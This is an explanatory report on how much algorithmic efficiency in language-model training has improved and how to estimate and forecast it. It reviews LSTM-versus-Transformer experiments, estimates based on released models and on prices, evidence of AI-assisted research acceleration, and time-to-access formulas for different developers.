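A developer can also gain efficiency by dividing compute differently between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into a bigger model, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and tokens only as C^0.27, where C is compute. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, which became known as the Chinchilla rule after their model. Later researchers traced the error in Kaplan's rule to small models, uncounted parameters and a badly chosen warm-up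 period at the start of training.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain and did not run an experiment to measure it. They assumed that the formula Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted gives the true loss for any number of parameters N and tokens D:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

With 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the Kaplan rule gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, and the formula gives a loss of about 2.22. A model with 3.2 billion parameters trained on 180 billion tokens would reach the same loss with only 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP, a 3.7-fold gain. At 10^20 FLOP the two rules give almost the same loss, so the gain from switching is small, but it grows in larger runs. These gains apply to a developer who had followed the Kaplan rule exactly, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that for many models nobody knows which rule the developers used.

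### Adding up the gains

Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct the 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP from these parts:

| Change | Gain | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with the Kaplan rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |

The shares are based on logarithms because the gains multiply, so a 10-fold gain counts as half of a 100-fold gain. The first two changes account for 88% of the total, and the gain from each depends on scale. "Everything else" includes a twofold gain for mixture-of-experts models, which Gundlach and colleagues took from published studies. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, the same reconstruction gives a total gain of only about 20-fold.

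The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 from released models. Commentary from early 2026 gives larger numbers because it relies on the first version of the paper. Epoch AI, for example, quotes a gain of over 20,000-fold at 10^23 FLOP.

### Problems with the extrapolation

None of these experimental runs used more than about 10^18 FLOP, so the Transformer's curve must be extrapolated over at least four orders of magnitude to reach a typical 2023 model. The LSTM's curve must be extrapolated much further, because an LSTM would need more than 10^25 FLOP to match that model, and nobody has trained one near that scale. Epoch AI also points out that scale dependence may itself change with scale, so a difference in slope between small models may not persist in large ones.

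Gundlach and colleagues tested how much their total efficiency gain depends on the scaling exponents. They made the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents 25% smaller or larger while keeping the predicted loss at 10^16 FLOP equal to the measured loss. The total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponents without fixing the curve to a measured point, the total ranged from 17 to 2,160,000. In every case, the LSTM-to-Transformer and Chinchilla changes accounted for most of the gain.

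Poor tuning of the LSTM could also produce a false difference in slope. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They took most settings from a 2017 study but dropped its recommendation to switch off some connections at random during training. In a small test, leaving those connections on lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9. On the LSTM's fitted curve, achieving the same improvement by adding compute would take roughly eight times as much, so another overlooked setting could also have a large effect.

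The 352-fold gain is also only a gain over the kind of LSTM that was available before the Transformer. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a newer relative of the LSTM reaches a lower training loss than Transformers for the same compute, so the 352-fold figure doesn't show that Transformers are inherently that much better than the whole LSTM family.

Droppo and Elibol independently found in 2021 that Transformers also scale more steeply than LSTMs on speech, which supports the direction of the result. But other studies have found little difference in slope between architectures. The evidence that the Transformer's advantage over older LSTMs grows with scale is fairly good, but the total of 3,360 is a rough extrapolation that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

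The experiments also leave out several sources of progress, including post-training and better data. Gundlach and colleagues cite estimated gains of up to threefold from better data and 1.68-fold from better tokenizers, which split text into tokens, but excluded both from the total as too uncertain. Their models read only 128 tokens, or about 100 words, at a time, so the experiments can't show gains from methods that make long texts practical. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes those methods as very important but doesn't quantify them, for lack of a good way to do so.

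The efficiency gain from mixture-of-experts models may be larger than the twofold estimate. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites one study that estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10^20. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with compute. If the studies are right, even more of the progress depends on scale than Gundlach and colleagues found.

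*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers a different explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have expected to have more compute and so developed methods that work best at large scale. With a fixed supply of compute, they might have looked for methods that suit small runs and found larger gains at that scale. The experiments can't rule this out, because they test only the methods that researchers developed.

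### A larger experiment that includes data

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured some of what the MIT experiments left out. They combined seven public training recipes, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2 in 2025, with seven public datasets from the same years. Their runs used between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. They measured performance by average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss, because a model's loss tends to be lower on text that resembles its own training data.

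At 10^19 FLOP, the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain over the oldest, and the newest dataset gave a 12-fold gain. The 3.7-fold gain is consistent with the finding that changes to the Transformer since 2017 bring modest gains in small runs. But Patel and Han did not repeat the LSTM comparison, so they did not test the largest difference in slope at a larger scale.

They conclude that gains from recipes and data are mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. Their compute figures suggest more overlap. If the separate gains of 3.7-fold and 12-fold were fully independent, they would multiply to 44-fold, but changing the recipe and dataset together gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Some of this difference may be noise, since they ran each combination only once.

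The 12-fold gain from data may not carry over to large models or other tests. The Pile, a dataset that includes computer code, scientific papers and legal opinions, did worse than an older collection of web pages, probably because the benchmarks mostly use ordinary English. Patel and Han also expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have room to learn from lower-quality text. They argue that better recipes have helped mainly by making large runs possible, because they keep training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. An experiment with small models can't measure that benefit.

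### A worked case: the nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Entrants use eight H100 chips and must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. The record time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement. By May 2026 the record was 81.2 seconds, according to *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026).

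This is a fixed-performance experiment, but it measures time, and a shorter time does not always mean fewer operations. One early record listed in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) cut the time from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes just by upgrading the PyTorch software library. To separate savings in FLOP from other savings in time, Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, used AI tools to estimate the FLOP each record required. The other savings contributed a factor of only about 1.1, so the compute-equivalent gain is roughly 28-fold. The contest's first entry already ran on highly optimised software, so time and FLOP could diverge much more with an older baseline. Sanderson and colleagues found that FlashAttention cut the training time of their larger model from 484 to 320 minutes with no saving in FLOP.

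The 28-fold gain is relative to a weak reference. The first improvement, from 45 to 31.4 minutes, came from tuning the learning rate and adding rotary encoding, already a standard technique. METR found that most of the first 20 records brought the code up to date with existing research. A developer who already used those techniques could gain much less from copying the winning entry.

It's also unclear how much of the gain would carry over to a large model. Gundlach found similar gains at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, slightly larger in the smaller model, but the contest's founder has said some of the tricks are unlikely to scale. At least one, the optimizer Muon, has scaled. It cut the training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes and is now used to train large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

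### What to report

A report of a measured gain should fully describe the reference method, including the data, the length of training and the version of the older design, since "an LSTM" can mean very different things. Publishing the code is better still, because a written description can include settings that the program ignores. METR reports that an AI agent working on the speedrun discovered that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings for months.

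A report of the experiment should give the compute of the smallest and largest runs and the gain at each. If the gain changes between them, the report should also give the fitted slopes and their uncertainty. It should clearly label any figure for a larger scale as an extrapolation.

Experimenters should describe their tuning in as much detail as the method itself. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and Ma (2025) retested ten optimizers, including several that others had described as 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. They tuned every optimizer carefully, including AdamW, and many of the gains shrank. The best group, which includes Muon, was 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in models of 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Experimenters should therefore say which settings they tuned for each method and how many values they tried. They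 should also say how many ideas they discarded, because the best of many noisy trials will tend to show too large a gain. The 81.2-second speedrun record improved on the previous one by 0.6 seconds after dozens of failed experiments.

A report of an efficiency gain should define its metric by stating the test data, the target performance level and the rule for counting compute. It should give both the FLOP count and the running time. If it gives separate gains for a method's components as well as the combined gain, it should say whether the experimenter added each component to the old design or removed it from the new one.

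A usable statement of the Transformer's gain would be that a modern version needs 7.9 times less compute than a one-layer LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3 on C4, and 29 times less to reach 4.4. Readers would also need to know that these figures measure the combined effect of all the changes between the two designs, and that they come from curves fitted to runs of at most about 10^18 FLOP, with 128-token inputs and learning rates tuned separately for each design. A developer planning a run of similar size could use the figures directly. For a run 10,000 times larger, they would also need the slopes of the fitted curves and a wide margin of error.

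## How to estimate the yearly rate of progress from released models

An experiment can show how much compute a particular change saves, but most forecasts require a rate for the whole field, which is how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same capability. Researchers usually estimate this rate from released models, using each model's release date, performance score and estimated training compute. They either draw a line through the models that reach a fixed capability with the least compute, or fit a formula that relates performance to compute and time.

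Neither approach gives a precise answer. In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho found that the error bars on published estimates range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Much of that range comes from limited data, but the estimates also measure different things.

### Fitting a line at a fixed capability

You first choose a capability level, such as a score of 50 on some index, and list every model that reaches it in order of release. You keep the first model and each later one that used less compute than every model before it. You then fit a straight line to the base-10 logarithm of compute against release date. If the line falls by s each year, the compute needed to reach that level falls by a factor of 10^s each year.

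Suppose five imaginary models reach the chosen score:

| Model | Years after model A | Training compute (FLOP) | Log of compute | Keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10^25 | 25.0 | Yes |
| B | 0.5 | 2 × 10^25 | 25.3 | No, A used less |
| C | 1 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 24.4 | Yes |
| D | 1.5 | 4 × 10^24 | 24.6 | No, C used less |
| E | 2 | 4 × 10^23 | 23.6 | Yes |

With three evenly spaced points, the slope of the best-fit line depends only on the first and the last. Here the slope is (23.6 − 25.0) / 2, or −0.7 a year, so the requirement falls by a factor of 10^0.7, or about 5, each year and halves about every five months.

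An error in one model's data can change this rate a lot. If model E used three times its estimated compute, the rate drops from 5-fold to 2.9-fold a year. The starting point matters too. If another company had a model as good as A on the same day, trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, but never published its compute, the true rate would be 3.2-fold a year. The fitted line would be too steep because A used more compute than it needed to. The method also tends to select models whose compute has been underestimated, because they are more likely to appear to have used the least compute so far.

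Short gaps between releases can produce absurd yearly rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. If compute fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year. Epoch AI gives this as an example of a figure that may not reflect any real progress in methods.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applied the line method to ten overlapping bands of capability, each with 6 to 12 models. The yearly rates ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. One band gave 300-fold, and the next, which covered two-thirds of the same range, gave 10-fold. Real progress can't have varied that much between bands that overlap so heavily, so most of the difference must be noise. Because of this noise, a rate from a single band isn't useful, though the median still is.

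### Fitting a statistical model

Researchers turned to statistical models partly because the line method depends so heavily on the chosen performance threshold. In work on image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu found that the time for compute requirements to halve could differ tenfold between thresholds. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) explains that they therefore fitted a formula based on scaling laws, which in effect averages over thresholds. However, the formula needs a lot of data and is unlikely to be exactly right.

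The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a simple formula of this kind. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind first combined 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one capability scale. A single benchmark is too hard for early models or too easy for recent ones, but benchmarks that overlap can link them all. The researchers then assumed that:

capability = k × ln(C) + b

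Here C is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the training method. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's models, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Meta trained the models in each family with the same methods and data but different amounts of compute, so differences within a family show the effect of compute alone. The average k was 0.168.

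Once k is known, subtracting k × ln(C) from a model's capability gives b. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement by adding compute, a developer would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much, so the estimated rate of progress is about 6-fold a year.

The weak point is k, because it appears in an exponent, so a small change in k can change the rate a lot. LLaMA 2 has a k of 0.20, which gives a rate of 4-fold a year, while LLaMA 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which gives 20-fold. Each family has only four models, so the estimate depends on slopes from just 12 models. The researchers also estimated k from every model with known compute, which gave a larger k and a rate of only 2.7-fold a year. That estimate is biased because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so fitting a line through all of them attributes some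 of the gains from better methods to compute.

### The main estimates

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected usable data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and measured performance by loss on two established text collections, WikiText and Penn Treebank. Their formula starts from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, but replaces parameters and data with "effective" parameters and data, which grow exponentially with the date of publication:

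L = A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

Fitting this formula gives one doubling time for effective parameters, T_N, and another for effective data, T_D. Since compute is proportional to parameters times data, the growth rates add:

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months. The actual estimate was a doubling time of 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3), or growth of 2.7-fold per year (1.8 to 6.3).

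That interval is probably too narrow, because it assumes that one version of the formula is correct. Ho and colleagues tested around 90 versions. When they pooled the ten that predicted best, the median doubling time was nearly the same, at 7.8 months, but the interval was 1.5 to 17.6 months. A doubling every 1.5 months would be 256-fold progress a year. Ho's 2026 review gives the estimate as 3-fold a year, with an interval of 1.5 to 64 after an update to the data.

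Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies the 22,000-fold gain mentioned earlier, but Ho and colleagues found no pair of models in the dataset that showed even a 10,000-fold gain. This isn't surprising, because nobody spent enormous amounts of compute on the methods of 2014. The long-run total therefore comes from extrapolating the formula, and it doesn't show that a tiny modern model can match a huge older one.

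Scher's December 2025 estimate covers models released between 2023 and 2025 and includes post-training. Scher used the line method with Epoch AI's compute estimates and an index that averages ten benchmarks. The median across capability levels was 16-fold a year. A weighted average, which gave more weight to levels with more models, was close to 60-fold. At one level the slope was 30,000-fold, partly because Grok 3 set the starting point and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute. Dropping Grok 3 and another very large model, Llama 3.1 405B, lowered the weighted average to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold, which is a good reason to prefer the median.

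As a check, Scher also compared two models from the same company. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, which implies a rate of about 40-fold a year. But the newer model writes much longer answers, so running it uses up some of the compute saved in training. Scher's overall guess was 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

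In the review for Epoch AI, Ho estimates that progress is about 10-fold a year once all training compute is counted, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. This is an informed guess, and Ho says it might change. Comparing two models suggests a slower rate of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. The small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

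| Estimate | Models | What it covers | Rate a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Pre-training, by loss | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%, updated) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Up to late 2025 | The most capable models, by benchmarks | 6-fold | 1 to 50 (across model families) |
| Scher | 2023–2025 | Catch-up, by benchmarks | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 (80%, around a guess of 20) |
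| Ho's judgement for Epoch AI | Review of earlier estimates | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

### Why the estimates differ

Scher measured catch-up progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to match an existing capability. Frontier progress, the rise in the best capability that the largest runs reach through better methods, is harder to observe. Measuring it directly would require training a model with an old method and a modern compute budget, then testing how capable it is. Catch-up progress can easily be faster because a follower knows that the result is possible, may know roughly how the leader achieved it, and can often train on the leader's outputs. The 6-fold estimate is closer to frontier progress because it is based on the most capable models. When the same researchers instead followed the models with the highest b, which get the most from their compute but may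 not be the most capable, the estimate rose to 9-fold.

Post-training raises the newer estimates. Ho and colleagues left it out in 2024, while later estimates use benchmark scores that include its benefits and compute figures that mostly leave out the compute it used. This hardly matters for most models up to 2025, because post-training was probably a small share of their total compute, but some developers now use a lot of compute for it. If reinforcement learning improves a model's score and the compute figure covers only pre-training, the gain from the extra compute is counted as better efficiency.

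Distillation is an obvious possible explanation for the fastest rates, but the evidence is mixed. The 6-fold estimate excludes models that developers are known to have distilled, and including them changed it only slightly, to 5-fold. The small change may only reflect how hard distilled models are to identify. Developers often don't disclose whether they trained on another model's outputs, and synthetic data is now so common that the distinction between distilled models and others is unclear. Whether to exclude distilled models depends on the question. A forecaster who wants to know when a second developer will catch up should include them, because the second developer can distil too.

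Benchmarks also favour newer models. In 2022 nobody was training models for tests of software tool use that did not yet exist, whereas developers today may train for the tests in an index. This can make an older model look less efficient than it was. Ho thinks this justifies only slightly more scepticism about fast rates, since models generalise to some extent beyond their benchmarks. Missing compute figures are probably a bigger problem. Several leading companies don't publish them, so the first model to reach a level may be absent from the data and, as in the worked example, a less efficient model may take its place.

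A deeper objection is that the statistical models assume all developers in a given year have equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this can bias the estimated rate of progress in either direction. If companies with better methods also train on more data, the models overestimate how much data reduces loss. They then attribute too little of the improvement over time to better methods, so the estimated rate is too low. If companies with better methods instead use less data than their rivals because they can stay ahead without it, the models underestimate the effect of data, and the estimated rate is too high.

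Whitfill simulated this with the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study and a true rate of 45% a year. The fitted rate was 16.5% when better methods went with more data (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when they went with less (a correlation of −0.5). The exact size of the error depends on how much companies differ, which nobody knows.

One hint about the real direction is that experiments that hold the method fixed find an exponent on data of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues got about 0.04. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by this exponent, so Whitfill estimates, as a first pass, that they overstated the rate by a factor of around nine. If that factor held for parameters as well as data, a 3-fold yearly gain would shrink to 3^(1/9)-fold, or about 13% a year, because the factor divides the exponential growth rate. That would change almost every forecast that uses the estimate.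 However, Whitfill notes that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, including the size of the models. Ho calls the argument potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" but still thinks a gain of several times a year is likely, because different methods and case studies support that conclusion.

The objection is weaker against the 6-fold estimate, which takes k from families of models that share a method. But it still assumes that a better method helps equally at every scale. The ablation experiments suggest that some of the measured progress may come from running the same methods with more compute.

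### Estimates based on prices

Prices are much easier to find than figures for training compute, but they reflect the cost of running a model. They can fall because of cheaper chips, stronger competition, smaller profit margins or software that serves more users per chip, none of which changes the compute needed for training.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found prices per token falling 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year at a fixed level of performance. Lower token prices save less money if the model needs more tokens to answer, so the paper measures the price of reaching a given benchmark result, and finds that it falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year. The paper then estimates gains in algorithmic efficiency at about 3-fold a year by considering only open models, where competition leaves less room for high margins, and dividing out the falling price of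 hardware.

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. This is close to Ho's 10-fold judgement for training, but the agreement seems to be a coincidence because the two figures measure different costs. The match between the 3-fold figure in *The Price of Progress* and the 3-fold estimate for pre-training seems coincidental for the same reason. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns against treating such matches as confirmation. It attributes falling running costs mostly to distillation. As the largest models improve, developers can use them to train better small models, which are cheap to run.

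Even the cost of training mixes several kinds of progress. OpenAI spent roughly $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, a small public program called nanochat could match it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, a 600-fold fall, or 2.5-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this might break down into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software that uses the hardware better, and 8 from better data. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations needed, together by 40-fold over the seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. The breakdown is a guess, but it shows how much the yearly fall in cost can differ from the rate used to calculate effective compute.

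### Algorithms or data

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, and Ho finds it hard to see how design changes could account for that.

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data accounts for much of the gap. In Millidge's experience, few recent changes to the algorithms have had a massive effect. The main exceptions are mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, both of which depend on having the right data. Better optimizers and network components have had tiny effects by comparison. Developers have also moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often synthetic text, and one data supplier, Surge AI, had over $1 billion in revenue in 2025.

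Byrnes reaches a similar view in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Byrnes thinks learning algorithms, apart from the Transformer itself, have improved training efficiency by less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year. This covers network designs, optimizers and similar changes, but not methods for handling long texts. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the current rate at about 4-fold a year. Over seven years, that rate would produce a 16,000-fold gain, which Byrnes finds unbelievable for algorithms alone. Some of the gain may come from data, and some may come from the double counting of chip utilisation described earlier. Amodei may also have meant that the rate is higher now than before, though Byrnes doubts that this explains much. Byrnes acknowledges having no experience of training language models, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that.

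The small-scale experiment in *pretraining progress is mostly data* supports this side. From 2019 to 2025, better data raised efficiency 1.51-fold a year and better training recipes raised it 1.24-fold. The 24% yearly gain from recipes is close to Byrnes's 30%. But these rates apply to public datasets and small models, and the experiment left out synthetic data and text written by experts, which companies now pay a lot for. So it probably understates both the total rate and, at the largest companies, the contribution of data.

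Better data doesn't explain all of the progress. The 2024 estimate still found a rate of about 3-fold a year using loss on fixed collections of ordinary text, where careful selection of training data should help less than it does on tests of knowledge and reasoning. However, its formula can't separate the effect of better data from that of better use of the same data. The 6-fold estimate was meant to exclude distilled models and those trained on a lot of synthetic data, which should have removed some of the largest data gains. Data is probably the larger source of recent gains on benchmarks, but it is much less certain that it is the larger source of improvements in loss.

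This affects which rate to use, because a developer won't necessarily improve at the average rate. One that copies published network designs but has ordinary data might improve by 30% a year while the leading companies improve several-fold.

### Is the rate rising?

Capabilities have probably accelerated since 2023. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of faster progress in three of the four measures it examined. The best fit had a separate trend for reasoning models, which started with a jump and then rose two to three times as fast as the trend for other models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that the best models began improving roughly twice as fast around April 2024. But its test also detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none.

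AI systems that help with research may now be raising the rate further. The most detailed evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. That baseline period begins around the time of the earlier acceleration, so the new speedup appears to be in addition to the earlier one.

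METR's estimate uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

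Outsiders can't fully check this. The case for a faster trend depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. The evidence from public models alone is less clear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that it could fit a single jump at the release of Claude Mythos, with no change in the trend before or after.

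Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up and that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. But in an interview that The News International covered in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the laboratory, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Progress may have sped up at only one of the two companies, or their indexes may respond differently to the same kind of progress. METR's lower figure for all developers fits either explanation. There is good evidence of acceleration at one company, but not yet enough to say that the whole field has doubled its pace.

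If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling the pace of improvement also takes much more than doubling the yearly efficiency multiplier. Suppose training compute grows 4-fold a year and efficiency 6-fold, so that effective compute grows 24-fold. For capability to improve twice as fast, effective compute would have to grow 24 × 24, or 576-fold, a year. With training compute still growing 4-fold, efficiency would have to grow 144-fold, so simply doubling 6 to 12 misapplies the formula. For capability to improve 1.4 times as fast, efficiency would have to grow about 21-fold. The size of the 144-fold figure is a reason to doubt this simple formula, since the index also reflects post-training and longer thinking.

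### Choosing a rate and a range

A suitable estimate has a definition that matches the question and a range at least as wide as the disagreement between methods. The values below are judgements based on the evidence above and are meant for rough planning. Each range should contain the true rate about four times in five.

| Question | Central rate a year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| How fast does the compute needed to match an existing model fall? | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
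| The same, for a developer that can freely train on a stronger model's outputs | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| How fast do better methods improve the most capable models? | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| How fast does pre-training improve, judged by loss and without a teacher? | 3-fold | 1.5 to 10 |
| How much can a developer gain from better network designs and optimizers alone? | 1.3-fold | 1.1 to 2 |

Price-based rates belong only in forecasts of what it will cost to run a model.

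Uncertainty about a rate compounds over time. At 10-fold a year, the compute requirement falls 100-fold in two years, but a yearly range of 2- to 50-fold becomes 4- to 2,500-fold. Fast and slow years won't cancel out most of this uncertainty, because most of it is about the long-run average. A forecast should use the low, central and high rates separately, and should rarely extend more than two or three years. A better estimate is needed only if the decision would differ between 4-fold and 2,500-fold. In that case, the next step is to collect compute figures for models close to the capability in question and fit a line to those, while keeping the wider range as a check.

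For forecasts that start in late 2026, the evidence from Anthropic is a reason to give more weight to the upper half of each range. A forecast of a leading company's own progress should also include a case above 50-fold. The evidence is much less informative about developers without access to the strongest models, so their central rate should stay the same until public data show a change.

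## How to forecast who can train a given capability, and when

To turn a yearly rate of progress into a forecast about a particular developer, you also need to know how much compute the capability takes today and how much the developer has. Dividing the compute required by the compute available gives the gap the developer has to close. The calculation is simple, but choosing the rate is harder because a small laboratory may gain much less from a new method than the company that invented it.

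### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues treat training as two conversions. Money buys compute, and compute buys performance. If i is the investment in dollars, b is the compute it buys and p is the resulting performance, then:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h improves as chips get cheaper, and f_a improves as training methods get better. On a graph of performance against money spent, either improvement shifts the curve to the left, so a given level of performance costs less and more actors can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The shift also raises the curve, so each actor gets better performance for the same money, which they call the performance effect.

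They adapted the model from Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), who asked in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* whether methods that learn from less data would help small firms compete with firms that own huge datasets. Tucker and colleagues write performance as f(d), where d is the amount of data, and assume that more data always helps. Better data efficiency turns f(d) into f(g(d)), where g(d) is larger than d. In one simple version, g(d) = a × d, which works like multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency. The same data then gives higher performance, and less data gives the old performance. But if everyone has the same methods, the firm with the most data still has the best system, so better efficiency only partly helps small firms compete.

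The same reasoning explains why large investors tend to reach a dangerous capability first. Suppose a capability requires 10^28 effective FLOP, measured against today's methods, and efficiency improves 10-fold a year. A leading company that trains with 10^27 FLOP reaches the capability in one year, a mid-sized company with 10^25 FLOP in three, and a university group with 10^23 FLOP in five. By the fifth year the leading company has 10^32 effective FLOP, 10,000 times the requirement, and has probably discovered several other capabilities that the university group can't yet reach.

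Large companies may not always be the first to discover a dangerous capability. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. A specialised biological model could therefore give a small actor a dangerous capability before any large company has it. A large company that gets the capability first but doesn't test its model thoroughly may also learn of it only after the public has access to the model.

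### The time-to-access formula

Let G be the gap, meaning the compute a capability needs today divided by the compute the actor has. If the requirement falls by a factor of a each year, the actor can train the capability once a^t equals G, so:

years to access = ln(G) / ln(a)

For an actor with a thousandth of the necessary compute, ln(G) is 6.9. The actor's own compute may grow too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that cheaper hardware multiplies it by about 1.3 a year. A growing budget multiplies it further. All of these factors multiply inside the logarithm. The table uses four of the yearly rates estimated from released models, and the last column assumes the actor doubles its spending every year.

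| Yearly efficiency gain | Efficiency alone | With hardware gains | With hardware gains and a doubling budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.3 years | 5.1 years | 3.4 years |
| 10-fold | 3.0 years | 2.7 years | 2.1 years |
| 16-fold | 2.5 years | 2.3 years | 1.9 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 years | 1.6 years | 1.4 years |

Only actors who buy or rent new chips benefit from the hardware gain, so a laboratory that keeps the same machines for three years gets none of it.

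The actor's compute is fairly easy to estimate. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second performs about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days, so a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 290 such chips, and a run a thousand times larger takes about 290,000. An error in this estimate has a limited effect on the forecast, because the formula uses the logarithm of the gap. If efficiency improves 10-fold a year, an actor with half as much compute as you thought needs less than four extra months. The forecast is far more sensitive to errors in the rate of efficiency gains. With the range of 2- to 50-fold a year suggested earlier for matching an existing model, a thousandfold gap takes from 1.8 to 10 years to close through efficiency alone.

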